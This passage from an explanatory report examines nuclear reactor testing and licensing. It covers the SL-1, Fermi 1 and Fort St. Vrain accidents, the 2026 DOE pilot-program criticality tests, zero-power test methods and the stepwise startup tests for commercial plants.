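DOME occupies EBR-II's old containment building. The DOE announced its completion in April 2026, and by December 7 Radiant had loaded half the fuel into the first reactor there, according to World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor to start up at test bed 'in days'* (2026). Radiant plans a continuous run of at least 150 hours at 3 megawatts. The run could test the reactor's controls and cooling, but it would reveal almost nothing about fuel at high burnup because it would fission only about 20 grams of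 uranium.

### Effects on licensing

The National Academies listed poor access to fuel and materials testing among the obstacles for advanced reactors, and warned that approvals could therefore take considerable time. Natrium's experience so far does not match that forecast. The NRC issued Natrium's construction permit without data from a VTR, and the first core will rely on fuel technology from EBR-II. The DOE did not plan to decide whether to build the VTR until 2027, and construction could have taken five years, so even a fully funded VTR would probably have started operating after Natrium's planned opening in 2031.

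Delay is more likely for designs that cannot draw on an earlier program. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) expected that concepts still needing to qualify fuel or structural materials would not be ready for demonstration until after 2030. The same applies to the longer-lasting fuel planned for Natrium. The American Nuclear Society made a similar distinction when it supported the VTR but accepted that some reactors could get their first licenses without it.

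Better modeling can reduce the number of irradiations. Bhowmik and colleagues recommend using it to design test samples and capsules, and they also recommend better sensors. But section 50.43(e) requires data to assess a code. A model of fuel at 10% burnup also gives little assurance about fuel at 20% if a new kind of damage appears in between. With fewer irradiations, developers depend more on models and have fewer measurements for correcting them.

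The loss of test reactors most clearly affects operating limits, such as those the NRC attached to its approval of the TRISO data. A company without access to a suitable test reactor can accept a lower burnup, which means replacing its fuel more often and at greater cost. Such limits protect the public well, provided the tested range covers the plant's conditions.

The company can then extend the limits by putting a few test assemblies among the ordinary fuel in its first plant. Owners of light-water reactors already do this. Southern Nuclear, for example, loaded trial rods of accident-tolerant fuel at its Hatch plant in early 2018. However, samples in a power plant age at about the same rate as the fuel around them, so they provide early warning of a cladding problem only if they go in well before the rest of the fuel. A fast test reactor could reveal such a problem years before it appeared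 in a commercial core.

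## What went wrong at SL-1, Fermi 1 and Fort St. Vrain

A test reactor can show how fuel and metal behave, but not how people will build, alter and run a whole plant. At three US reactors, the trouble came mostly from outside the areas their designers had studied hardest. At SL-1 in Idaho, three men died in 1961 after one of them pulled a control rod too far. At Fermi 1 in Michigan, a loose metal plate blocked the coolant in 1966, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, but water leaks and other faults kept it idle for most of its life. More testing would probably have helped at Fort St. Vrain and might have helped at Fermi 1, but the people in charge of SL-1 already had the information they needed.

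### SL-1's missing boron and sticking rods

SL-1 was the prototype of a small boiling-water plant for remote military bases and produced 3 megawatts of heat. Argonne National Laboratory designed it, first ran it in August 1958, and handed it to the contractor Combustion Engineering in February 1959. A military crew operated it from day to day.

The physics of SL-1 was familiar, but the way boron was added to its core was a compromise. A fresh core holds extra fuel so that it can run for years, and designers offset the surplus with a burnable poison, such as boron, which absorbs neutrons and is used up along with the fuel. *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the report of the Atomic Energy Commission's investigation board, says that Argonne originally planned to mix boron into the fuel. After development problems, the laboratory instead welded thin strips of aluminum and boron to the sides of the fuel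 assemblies to get the fuel sooner.

In 1959, inspectors saw that the strips were bowing between their welds. In August 1960 they found large pieces missing, and more material flaked off when they pulled assemblies out by hand. A rough estimate put the loss at 18% of the boron. A report on the problem recommended that the crew stop the routine inspections and keep running the reactor. In November, workers put cadmium, another absorber, into two unused control rod positions to recover some of the lost margin.

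SL-1's core had only five control rods, and the central one had the strongest effect. By late December, raising it about 17 inches would have started a chain reaction even with the other four fully inserted. According to the board, withdrawing the central rod alone could have made the reactor critical at any time since its first startup.

The rods had also been sticking. When operators shut the reactor down on December 23, three of the five failed to drop properly, but the central rod fell cleanly in 0.81 seconds.

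### The accident of January 3, 1961

The accident happened during maintenance, with the reactor shut down:

1. Early on January 3, a crew disconnected the control rod drives so that the day shift could place 44 cobalt devices for measuring neutrons in the core.
2. That evening, three servicemen began to reconnect the drives. The job involved lifting each rod a few inches by hand.
3. Someone raised the central rod about 20 inches, very quickly. That was about 3 inches past the point at which the reactor became critical.
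4. The power surged, and the heat turned water in the core to steam.
5. The steam drove the water above it against the lid of the vessel. The explosion killed all three men.

The power surged so quickly because of how fission releases neutrons. It releases most of them at once, but a little under 1% appear seconds later. A reactor in normal operation needs these delayed neutrons to keep the chain reaction going, so its power changes slowly enough for operators to respond. If moving a rod adds enough reactivity for the immediate neutrons to sustain the reaction alone, the power can multiply within thousandths of a second. Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences* puts the peak at nearly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the reactor's rated power, for about 4 milliseconds.

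In May 1961, the board was still not certain what had started the explosion. General Electric engineers later took the reactor apart. *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 thru July 1962* records that they found the central rod jammed at the 20-inch withdrawal position. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, the investigators also built a mock-up and had men of different strengths lift a rod of the same weight. They concluded that only lifting the rod by hand could explain the evidence.

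Nobody knows why the man lifted the rod so far. The board's least implausible explanation was that the rod stuck and then came free while someone was pulling hard. A short history by Idaho National Laboratory says the central rod had a record of sticking. But the board heard testimony that this rod had never given trouble, although it found at least one record of trouble. The rod also dropped cleanly on December 23, which makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

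More tests would have added little. The board found that the contractor and the Atomic Energy Commission's operating staff knew about all the factors that might have contributed. But no one outside the project had a duty to ask whether the reactor should still be running. The commission's licensing staff and its advisory committee had reviewed the original design, but had no assigned duty to review this government-owned reactor after that. The site's safety committee did not routinely examine operating experience.

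Commissioner Robert Wilson told Congress that in future designs, moving a single rod would not be enough to make a reactor critical, Idaho National Laboratory reports. Designers now check that a reactor stays shut down with its most effective rod fully withdrawn. Later drives also limit how fast a rod can move, according to What Is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster*. The single-rod rule is a strong safeguard because it works no matter why the rod is pulled.

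### Fermi 1's permit and the missing data

Fermi 1 was a much bigger technical step. In January 1956, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a sodium-cooled fast reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. It would produce 100 megawatts of electricity and breed plutonium from uranium-238.

The main evidence came from Experimental Breeder Reactor I in Idaho, a far smaller reactor. In November 1955, during a test with very little coolant flow, its fuel rods bowed as they heated. The bowing increased the reactivity, and part of the core melted. Under some conditions, the reactor therefore became more reactive as it got hotter, whereas designers want reactivity to fall as temperature rises.

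The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the Fermi application in June 1956. It wrote that the design went further beyond "the existing state of the art" than any comparable industrial proposal, and that there was too little information to assure safe operation at the site. The committee wanted proof that the new core would not repeat the behavior seen in Idaho. It also asked for experiments to test whether melted fuel could fall together and restart the chain reaction, and for faster work on EBR-II, which could serve as a prototype.

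Harvey Brooks, who chaired the committee's group on fast reactors, was fairly confident that experiments could settle the question of temperature and reactivity. He worried more about problems nobody had listed. He wrote that new technologies always bring surprises, that many can be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that still affect safety, and that the main purpose of a prototype was to find them.

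The commission granted the construction permit on August 4, 1956, on condition that the company prove the final design safe before operating it. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, had already told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

Three labor unions challenged the permit. The D.C. Circuit ruled for them in *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, Afl-Cio v. United States* (1960), holding that the commission had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

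Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority. The commission's rules required reasonable assurance, before construction, that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run safely at the site, but left the judgment on the final design until later. Brennan thought this sensible for a fast-changing technology, because engineers might solve a problem while building the plant. Congress's atomic energy committee had also known of the practice for years without trying to change it.

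The unions feared that the commission would hesitate to refuse an operating license once the company had spent heavily on the plant. Brennan answered that the law barred the commission from considering the investment. The company was building at its own risk, and the unions could contest the operating license and go back to court.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, dissented. He argued that the safety finding had to come before construction, because the section on construction permits treated a permit as a license and contained no separate, weaker safety standard. Douglas also doubted that a legal ban on considering the company's investment would work. After a company had spent millions, he wrote, the momentum would be on its side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He called the majority's reading "a light-hearted approach" to an extremely dangerous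 process.

Later events favored the majority on the questions the advisory committee had raised in 1956. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962), the committee said that new data from British and Soviet fast reactors, two new cores in the Idaho reactor and other research had removed its earlier reservations. It supported operation at up to 1 megawatt of heat, 0.5% of the planned power.

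This outcome does not answer Douglas's warning about what a regulator would do if the results were bad after the plant was built, because the results at Fermi 1 were good. Plants are still built before those results are available, and Natrium is one example.

### The loose plate

Fermi 1 started up in 1963 and reached half its planned power in July 1966. To address one of the committee's worries, the designers had put cone-shaped flow guides below the core. These directed sodium upward and would spread out any melted fuel that fell on them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains that thin zirconium liners protected the guides from heat. Touran (2022) dates their installation to 1959, three years after the construction permit.

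Operators at Fermi 1 noticed unusual temperatures in the core in the summer of 1966. They moved fuel assemblies to different positions to investigate and raised the power again on October 5. They shut the reactor down when radiation alarms went off. A piece of liner had come loose and blocked about 97% of the sodium flow to two assemblies. At the same power, each kilogram of sodium still reaching them would have to carry about 33 times as much heat. At very low power there is little heat to carry, so the fault could stay hidden.

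The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* reports that nearly 40% of one fuel assembly and about 25% of the other melted. It gives the reactor's power at the time as 50%, while Touran gives about 30%. Nobody was hurt. Workers removed the remaining liners and installed a system to detect such faults sooner. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972.

The accident was the kind of surprise Brooks had described. A stricter safety finding in 1956 would not have prevented it, because the liners were not yet part of the design. A flow test of the finished inlet might have shaken a liner loose before there was fuel above it, but only if the test had lasted long enough for the fastening to fail. A better inlet was a surer remedy, and Touran concludes that designers should make inlets hard to block and free of parts that can break off.

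Because the liners were part of a safety feature, section 50.43(e) would now require an applicant to assess how they might affect core cooling, but the applicant could still overlook the possibility of a loose plate.

### Peach Bottom 1 and Fort St. Vrain

Fort St. Vrain had a working predecessor in Peach Bottom 1, a helium-cooled plant in Pennsylvania that produced 40 megawatts of electricity and ran commercially from 1967 to 1974. The simple carbon coating on the first core's fuel particles swelled and cracked, and some of the graphite sleeves around the fuel broke. A second core with better particles performed well, and the plant ran reliably until it closed.

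Fort St. Vrain was designed for 330 megawatts of electricity, about eight times as much as Peach Bottom. Its fuel sat in stacked hexagonal graphite blocks instead of the long cylindrical elements used at Peach Bottom. Its circulators, which blew helium through the core, had steam turbines and bearings lubricated by water under pressure, whereas Peach Bottom's had electric motors and oil-lubricated bearings.

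At Fort St. Vrain, a flow of clean helium was supposed to keep the bearing water out of the reactor. When the pressures went out of balance, water got past the seals. Operators then had to dry the reactor out, which could take weeks. The plant first became critical in January 1974 but did not enter commercial operation until 1979.

The water also threatened the reactor's shutdown systems. In June 1984, 6 of the 37 pairs of control rods failed to fall into the core on an automatic signal, and operators had to drive them in with motors. Investigators suspected moisture and debris in the drives but did not establish the cause. The backup system used hoppers of small balls containing boron. In a test later that year, one hopper released only part of its load because moisture had formed crystals that stuck the balls together. If moisture also stopped the rods, a leaking bearing had weakened both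 the main shutdown system and its backup. Separate tests of the two systems could easily miss such a common-cause failure.

In late 1977, as operators raised the power, temperatures in parts of the core began to swing up and down every few minutes. Engineers traced the swings to columns of graphite blocks that shifted slightly and changed the gaps through which helium flowed. They tied the tops of the columns together in 1979, and the swings stopped. Peach Bottom could not have revealed this problem because its core had no such columns.

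Fort St. Vrain's TRISO fuel performed well throughout and released much less radioactive gas than the design allowed. But over its commercial life, the plant produced only about 15% of the electricity it could have generated at continuous full power. Its owner closed it in 1989, after more trouble with a control rod and the discovery of cracks in the steam generators.

A long test of a complete circulator before startup, with its water and helium supplies and deliberate pressure upsets, could have found the bearing leaks and would have cost far less than years of lost output. The temperature swings would have been harder to catch, since reproducing them probably required a large part of the core at realistic flow.

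### Whether the cases show a pattern

Two other early US accidents complicate the lesson engineers often draw from such histories, that new reactors fail because of auxiliary parts and late changes rather than novel physics. One was at the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California, where tetralin, an organic liquid that cooled the pump seals, leaked into the sodium and helped block the coolant channels. The Department of Energy's *Daniel Report on SRE Total* (2023) covers the contamination and the fuel damage that followed in July 1959.

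| Problem | Where it began | Did novel core behavior cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| SL-1, power surge | Core that one rod could start, with failing boron strips | No |
| Fermi 1, melted fuel | Protective liner added during construction | No |
| Fort St. Vrain, water leaks | Circulator bearings | No |
| Fort St. Vrain, temperature swings | Shifting columns of fuel blocks | Yes |
| Sodium Reactor Experiment, fuel damage | Fluid from pump seals | No |
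| Experimental Breeder Reactor I, melted fuel | Bowing fuel rods | Yes |

SL-1 fits the pattern poorly. The boron strips were a late change, but the basic weakness was in the core itself, and the crew could have avoided the accident by not raising the rod.

Even if ordinary parts had caused the main trouble at all three plants, that would prove little, because most of a plant's parts are ordinary. If nine-tenths of the parts were ordinary and every part was equally likely to cause the main trouble, the probability of this result would be 0.9³, or 73%. Engineers had also studied the novel physics hardest. At Fermi 1, they spent six years on experiments about reactivity, and the reactor then behaved well in that respect. This may mean that the testing worked, so a developer would be wrong to conclude that the physics needs less of it.

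These reactors are also famous because they went wrong, while other early units ran well. Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the first large US nuclear power station, operated from 1957 to 1982, and Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, another early pressurized-water plant, ran for about 30 years. Both could draw on the Navy's work with submarine reactors. EBR-II was about fifty times as powerful as its predecessor and also ran for 30 years, so a first unit can succeed despite a large step in size. The first AP1000, at Sanmen in China, entered service in 2018 after lengthy testing exposed faults in its coolant pumps. A pump fault still kept the second Sanmen unit out of service for most of 2019.

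The successes and failures together support the narrower conclusion that a good test program for the core provides little evidence that the pumps, seals and fastenings around it will work. Developers should test those parts together with the systems that supply them, and review late additions as carefully as the original design.

The warning signs were harder to act on than they look in hindsight. SL-1's crew logged sticking rods, Fermi 1's operators saw odd temperatures, and Fort St. Vrain had repeated leaks before its rods failed to drop. But plants also produce odd readings that come to nothing, and histories seldom record them. An operator who stopped for every anomaly would seldom run a new reactor. The case for stopping was clearest at SL-1, where the operators knew that part of the boron was missing and that the rods were unreliable. Both faults reduced their ability to keep the reactor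 shut down.

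## Small test reactors as a step toward commercial plants

Discovering a faulty pump or a blocked coolant channel costs much less in a small reactor than in a full-size plant, so several US developers are starting with test reactors. Kairos Power is building one called Hermes in Tennessee under an NRC permit, and in the summer of 2026 five reactors reached criticality under DOE authorization. The five tests produced useful measurements of the chain reaction, but only Valar Atomics' Ward 250 could produce more than a very small amount of heat. The other four tests therefore provided almost no evidence about cooling or how the fuel will age.

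### Why developers start small

The amount of radioactive material in a core depends mainly on the reactor's power and how long it has run. Hermes is designed to produce 35 megawatts of heat, about 1% as much as a large plant, so there would be much less to release in an accident. The operators would also have only about 1% as much decay heat to remove.

Test reactors also face lighter regulation than commercial plants. Section 104(c) of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" on research and test reactors as it needs to protect the public and national security. Section 50.43(e) does not apply to these reactors, so a developer can use one to collect the evidence it will later need for a commercial plant.

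Some of the evidence needed for a new design can come only from a reactor. Engineers set the heater power in an electrically heated rig, but a reactor's power depends on the temperature of its fuel and coolant, which in turn depends on the power. Neutrons in a reactor also damage the metal and make the coolant radioactive while heat and chemistry act on both.

Results from a small test reactor still have to be scaled up to a commercial plant, and the small reactor may lack the part that later causes problems. Peach Bottom 1, for example, did not have the fuel columns that shifted at Fort St. Vrain.

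### Hermes and Kairos's unfueled test units

Hermes uses TRISO fuel pebbles cooled by Flibe, a molten salt of lithium, beryllium and fluorine. The NRC issued its construction permit in December 2023, a little over two years after Kairos applied, and work on the site began in 2024. According to the construction magazine ENR, this was the first US permit in more than 50 years for a reactor that is not cooled by ordinary water. Kairos still needs an operating license before it can run Hermes.

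Kairos wants to use Hermes to show that it can produce nuclear heat affordably, ENR reports, and the reactor will not make electricity at first. The pebbles float in the salt, so they enter the core at the bottom and leave at the top, and engineers need to know how they move in between. Engineers should be able to use Hermes to study this and to measure how the core responds to temperature changes, how fast the salt corrodes steel under irradiation, and how much tritium the salt produces and where it goes.

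Kairos planned to run Hermes for only about four years, which is too short to reveal corrosion that builds up slowly over a commercial plant's life. Like the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment, Hermes has no steam system, so it cannot settle the question of tritium leaks. Its successor, Hermes 2, is meant to produce electricity and could help answer that question. Kairos broke ground on Hermes 2 in April 2026 and expects it to operate by 2030, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Kairos Power breaks ground on first power-producing reactor in Oak Ridge* (2026).

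Before running Hermes, Kairos is building a series of Engineering Test Units, which have no nuclear fuel. The first, in Albuquerque, New Mexico, pumped about 12 tonnes of hot Flibe for more than 2,000 hours. Kairos used the second mainly to practice making the vessel and assembling the plant from modules. It is building the third beside Hermes, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company will apply what it learns from building that unit directly to the reactor.

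These units address the weakness that Fort St. Vrain exposed, because they let Kairos run pumps, seals and valves together for long periods and then take them apart without handling radioactive metal. They cannot produce tritium, neutron damage or a chain reaction that responds to temperature, so Kairos will have to test those effects in Hermes.

### The molten-salt research reactor at Abilene

Abilene Christian University in Texas plans a reactor that would produce up to 1 megawatt of heat from uranium dissolved in the salt itself. The university applied for a construction permit in August 2022, and the NRC issued it in September 2024, its first for a salt-fueled reactor. Like Kairos, the university still needs an operating license.

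At 1 megawatt, the Abilene design qualified as a research reactor, which faces a lighter NRC review than a test reactor. When the university applied, NRC rules classed a liquid-fueled reactor above 1 megawatt as a test reactor.

The operators of the Abilene reactor can repeat some measurements from the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment at Oak Ridge, using modern instruments, calibration records and fuel enriched to less than 20%. They can study how the salt's chemistry changes as uranium splits, which fission products stay dissolved, and how quickly the salt corrodes metal. Agreement with the Oak Ridge results would give developers the corroboration that those results now mostly lack. But the Abilene reactor has only about one-eighth of the earlier reactor's power, so it cannot show how a larger salt-fueled core behaves. Natura Resources, which sponsors the project, wants to use the experience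 in a larger commercial reactor.

### The DOE Reactor Pilot Program

In Executive Order 14301, signed in May 2025, President Trump told the Department of Energy (DOE) to create a quicker path for test reactors, with the goal of bringing at least three to criticality by July 4, 2026. The DOE selected 11 projects that August, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones*.

To get DOE authorization, a developer submits a preliminary and then a final safety analysis. The department then conducts a readiness review to check that the staff, equipment and procedures match what it approved. The process moved quickly for Valar, which received preliminary approval in February 2026 and final approval on April 23, then reached criticality on June 18.

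Four reactors met the July 4 deadline, and Oklo's Groves followed a month later.

| Reactor | Critical in 2026 | Intended coolant | What the authorized test involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | June 4 | Sodium, in sealed heat pipes | No heat-removal system, less than a month of operation |
| Valar Ward 250 | June 18 | Helium | Up to 250 kilowatts of heat, about a year of operation |
| Deployable Energy Unity | By July 1 | Helium | Core in an open water tank near room temperature |
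| Aalo critical test reactor | July 4 | Sodium | At most 10 watts, with no sodium |
| Oklo Groves | August 5 | None needed at test power | At most 100 watts |

The dates come from POWER Magazine's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*, Nuclear Engineering International, Patel's *Deployable Energy’s Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL* (2026), and the American Nuclear Society's *Oklo’s Isotope Test Reactor achieves criticality* (2026). Unity was not among the original 11 projects. The DOE admitted Deployable Energy in April 2026 through a follow-up program, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad.

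Aalo's test does not appear to cover the behavior of hot sodium, although POWER Magazine expected it to. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination* (2026) for the project describes a dry assembly with no sodium system, and Aalo says it would test the core before adding sodium.

Groves also has a different purpose from Oklo's planned power plant, the sodium-cooled Aurora. The Department of Energy's *CX-271014* (2026) describes Groves as a way to gain experience for reactors that make medical and industrial isotopes.

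### How a zero-power test works

At "zero power", a reactor sustains a chain reaction with almost no heat. The procedure for Unity, set out in the Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination* (2026) for that test, was typical:

1. The team fills the core with stainless steel rods in place of some of the fuel.
2. A small piece of californium supplies neutrons, and detectors count them.
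3. The team replaces steel rods with fuel rods and adds water, the moderator, in small steps.
4. After each step, the team measures how much the core multiplies the neutrons from the source.
5. When the reaction sustains itself, the team takes its measurements and drains the water to stop it.

The multiplication tells the team how close the core is to criticality. Suppose each neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, where *k* is less than 1. One neutron from the source then produces a total of

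*M* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0.9 the multiplication *M* is 10, and at *k* = 0.99 it is 100. Because 1/*M* equals 1 − *k*, it falls to zero at criticality, so the team can plot it against the number of fuel rods and extend the line to zero to estimate how many rods criticality requires. If a core with 100 rods multiplies the source by 4 and one with 120 rods multiplies it by 10, 1/*M* has fallen from 0.25 to 0.10 and at that rate would reach zero at about 133 rods. The plot is usually curved, so the team adds only a few rods at a time and recalculates.

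The result is the critical mass, the smallest amount of fuel that can sustain the chain reaction in that arrangement. Engineers compare it with the figure from their computer code. A large difference would mean that the code has the wrong data on how neutrons interact with the materials, or that the core does not match the drawings.

Engineers can also measure rod worth, the amount of reactivity that a control rod adds or removes. They withdraw a rod slightly and time how long the power takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. If that takes *T* seconds, the added reactivity in dollars is roughly

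*ρ* ≈ 1/(1 + *λT*)

Here *λ* is the average decay rate for the sources of delayed neutrons, about 0.08 per second, so a time of 100 seconds corresponds to about 0.11 dollars. One dollar is the dangerous point where the immediate neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, as happened at SL-1. Engineers repeat the measurement along the rod's travel to learn whether the rods can hold the reactor shut down.

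The team can also measure some temperature effects by warming the whole core a few degrees with electric heaters and recording how much reactivity it loses. But the fuel and its surroundings are then at the same temperature, whereas in a reactor at power the fuel is hotter than the coolant. That difference mattered greatly in the EBR-II tests.

A test campaign can produce much of this information. In November 2025, before Ward 250 was finished, Valar tested an experimental core called NOVA with Los Alamos National Laboratory. POWER Magazine reports that the team spent a week on 10 critical arrangements and 26 subcritical tests, and used the data to check its codes and its calculations of rod worth. These tests provide good evidence about the physics of a fresh, cold core, which is useful to have before raising the power.

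### What zero power leaves untested

Immediately after a long run at 10 watts, Aalo's core would produce about 0.65 watts of decay heat. Immediately after a long run at roughly 30 megawatts of heat, the power needed to generate 10 megawatts of electricity, it would produce about 2 megawatts of decay heat. The 10-watt test doesn't show whether a cooling system can remove that much heat.

Running at such low power also produces almost no burnup. In a year at 10 watts, a core would split about 4 milligrams of the nearly 2 tonnes of uranium in Aalo's fuel. The fuel stays essentially fresh, so nobody can learn how its cladding ages, how fission products affect the chain reaction, or how an equilibrium core behaves.

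A zero-power test covers only a small part of the three things that section 50.43(e) requires an applicant to show. Measurements of rod worth help show that control rods can shut down a cold core, but the test does not check passive cooling. It also cannot show how the safety features affect one another, because most of them are absent. For assessing computer codes, it provides good data on the chain reaction in steady, cold conditions, but none on loss of cooling or other accidents at power.

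The Department of Energy (DOE) sometimes described the results more generously. When Mark-0 reached criticality, the DOE (2026) announced that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". But the *Categorical Exclusion Determination* that the department issued for Mark-0 describes a reactor with no means of removing heat or making electricity. It also classes the project as small-scale research, a category that excludes demonstrations of whether a technology would be viable at a larger scale. John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, called the result proof that the system works but stressed that it was not full-power operation.

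This difference affects what a company can claim when it cites such a test under the NRC's October 2026 rule. Mark-0 can support a claim about control rods, but not one about heat pipes.

### Tests that produce heat

Of the five reactors, only Ward 250 was built to produce useful heat. On July 1, 2026, Valar raised it to 37% of full power and used its electricity to run a desktop computer.

Published accounts disagree about how much electricity Ward 250 made. Deseret News (2026) and Nuclear Engineering International give about 100 kilowatts, while Move the Needle's *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (2026) gives about 10. The higher figure cannot be electricity, because it exceeds the heat the reactor was producing. The Department of Energy's *Valar Ward250 Research Reactor* (2026) gives a full power of 250 kilowatts of heat, so at 37% power the reactor would have produced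 about 93 kilowatts of heat. The American Nuclear Society's *Valar’s Ward 250 reaches criticality in Utah* (2026) reports that Valar's founder, Isaiah Taylor, has indicated that Ward 250 is a 100-kilowatt reactor, which would make the heat even lower. The 100 kilowatts was probably heat, and about 10 kilowatts of electricity is plausible for the simple thermoelectric generator that Valar used.

Even so, the run went beyond a zero-power test, because helium had to carry heat out of a core of TRISO fuel. The DOE authorized about a year of operation, during which Valar can check its codes against measured temperatures and power changes and test its methods for detecting damaged fuel. But the reactor will use less than 1% of its fissile material in that time. The test will also provide little evidence about removing decay heat from Valar's planned commercial unit. That unit would probably produce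 about 50 to 60 times as much heat, and a small core cools more easily because it has more surface area relative to its volume.

Radiant's Kaleidos should provide more evidence. The DOE authorized its startup on December 4, 2026, after a readiness review of more than three weeks, according to Joule Post's *DOE Clears Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos Microreactor for Startup at Idaho Lab* (2026). World Nuclear News reported three days later that the reactor had not yet reached criticality. After the planned 150-hour run at full power, Radiant wants to accumulate the equivalent of 60 full-power days. Joule Post says the reactor has the same design as the one Radiant intends to sell, so scaling would be much less of a problem than for Ward 250. Radiant expects the core to last years, so 60 days would still be a small part of its life.

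Antares and Aalo have each divided their remaining work into nuclear and non-nuclear tests. Antares ran an electrically heated prototype at full thermal power for more than six months and plans another campaign with new heat pipes. Its chief executive, Jordan Bramble, said in a public statement in POWER Magazine that such tests are easier because they don't need a regulator's approval and engineers can take the equipment apart. Antares then plans to run Mark-1, a complete reactor that makes electricity, in 2027.

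Aalo has run a core without sodium and is now testing sodium in a separate loop with no nuclear fuel, which serves as its integral test facility. It will need Aalo-X, the full-power reactor it is building next door, to test how the temperature of the core affects the sodium and vice versa.

### Objections to the rules and the schedule

The DOE rewrote many of its safety rules during the program. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had cut hundreds of pages from its safety and security orders and shared the new versions with companies before the public could see them. Critics said this weakened protections and made it hard for outsiders to judge the reviews. The DOE answered that removing unnecessary rules would encourage innovation without making reactors less safe. The companies also defend the process. Aalo calls the DOE's safety analysis one of the department's most rigorous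 steps and compares it to the final safety report the NRC requires.

Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) observed two of Aalo's design reviews at the company's request. They found that the DOE documents did not cover some basic parts of an NRC application, such as the inspections and tests that would show that a finished plant matches its license. They also wanted the reasons for design choices written down. Their comments show that a company cannot simply resubmit its DOE paperwork to the NRC. The comments do not support the critics' claim that the DOE's review was weak, because the staff did not judge whether the test reactor was safe.

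A second dispute concerns environmental review. In February 2026, the DOE created an exemption from detailed review for advanced reactors. The Clean Air Task Force (2026) objected that this exemption, unlike the department's older ones, has no objective limits, such as acreage, even though advanced reactors differ greatly in their effects. NIRS (2026) and other groups also opposed it. The DOE responds that it checks each project. According to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE announces NEPA exclusion for advanced reactors* (2026), a project qualifies only if its fuel, design, radioactive inventory and operating plans sufficiently reduce the risk to people off the site and it can manage its waste.

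The DOE has the stronger case on the zero-power tests. Its analysis of Unity put the off-site dose from a sudden power surge at about 0.0035 rem, less than a thousandth of the department's 5-rem design goal. The objection is stronger for reactors that run at megawatts for months, because the same exemption has no stated power limit. The complaint about timing is also fair in Valar's case, because the DOE signed the environmental determination for Ward 250 on April 22, 2026, about seven months after the company broke ground.

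Low power protects the public better than it protects the operators. A core that is producing no heat can still surge in power if someone adds reactivity too quickly, as happened at SL-1. Unity's designers relied on draining the water quickly, and Mark-0 had automatic and manual shutdown systems. Such safeguards work only if people build and use them properly, and a rushed schedule could lead to mistakes in either. None of the published accounts of the five startups describes an accident, but five short campaigns are far too few to show that the faster process is as safe as the old one.

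The deadline also affected what the companies tested. Trump's goal was criticality, which a company can reach without pumps, coolant or a generator, and the DOE's plan for Unity set July 4 as the target for finishing testing. Starting with a cold core is sound practice even without a deadline, so the tests still had value. But the deadline gave companies an incentive to do the quickest part of the work, and they left the harder questions about cooling and fuel for later reactors.

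## Startup tests and the stepwise rise to full power

A commercial plant also goes through zero-power measurements, but as one stage of a much longer startup. The owner first tests the equipment without fuel. After the first chain reaction, the owner raises the power in steps, stopping at each to compare the plant's behavior with predictions. Startup tests are good at finding construction faults and errors in models of normal operation, but they provide much less evidence about accidents. The closest recent test to a full-size safety demonstration was in 2023 at China's HTR-PM plant, where engineers cut off forced cooling while each reactor was at 80% of its design power.

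### The order of the tests

An applicant for a US operating license must submit a plan for startup tests. The standard guidance is the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.68, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). Owners may use other methods if they can justify them. Owners of sodium- or helium-cooled plants would have to adapt the guide. The NRC marked the guide for revision after a review in April 2023.

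| Phase | Reactor power | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fuel | None | Pumps, valves, emergency power supplies, cranes at 125% of their rated load |
| Fuel loading | None | Neutron counts as fuel goes in, control rod drop times |
| First criticality | Almost zero | Rod positions and boron concentration compared with predictions |
| Low-power tests | Usually below 5% | Rod worth, effect of temperature on reactivity, natural circulation |
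| Power ascension | In steps to 100% | Heat distribution in the core, vibration, response to sudden upsets |

The NRC wants owners to arrange the tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. Machines should run long enough to reach their normal temperatures and pressures, because many defects and installation errors cause failures early. Owners have typically allowed at least nine months for tests before fuel loading and three months for tests after it, and an owner who plans a much shorter schedule should explain why.

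After loading the fuel, operators time the drop of each control rod with the plant hot and cold, and with the coolant flowing and still. If a rod's drop time is more than two standard deviations from the average, they should repeat the test several times. In a plant with 60 rods, about three would have drop times outside that range by chance, so an outlier does not always mean a faulty rod.

Operators then approach criticality slowly enough that power takes at least about 30 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7. This keeps reactivity to roughly a quarter of a dollar, far below the dangerous level of one dollar.

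### What happens at a hold

In a pressurized-water reactor, the owner should pause the rise in power at about 25%, 50% and 75% of full power. At each level, engineers measure how heat is distributed through the core, how reactivity changes with power, how much pipes and vessel parts vibrate, and how much radiation gets through the shielding. They also check that the instruments give consistent readings of how much heat the core is producing.

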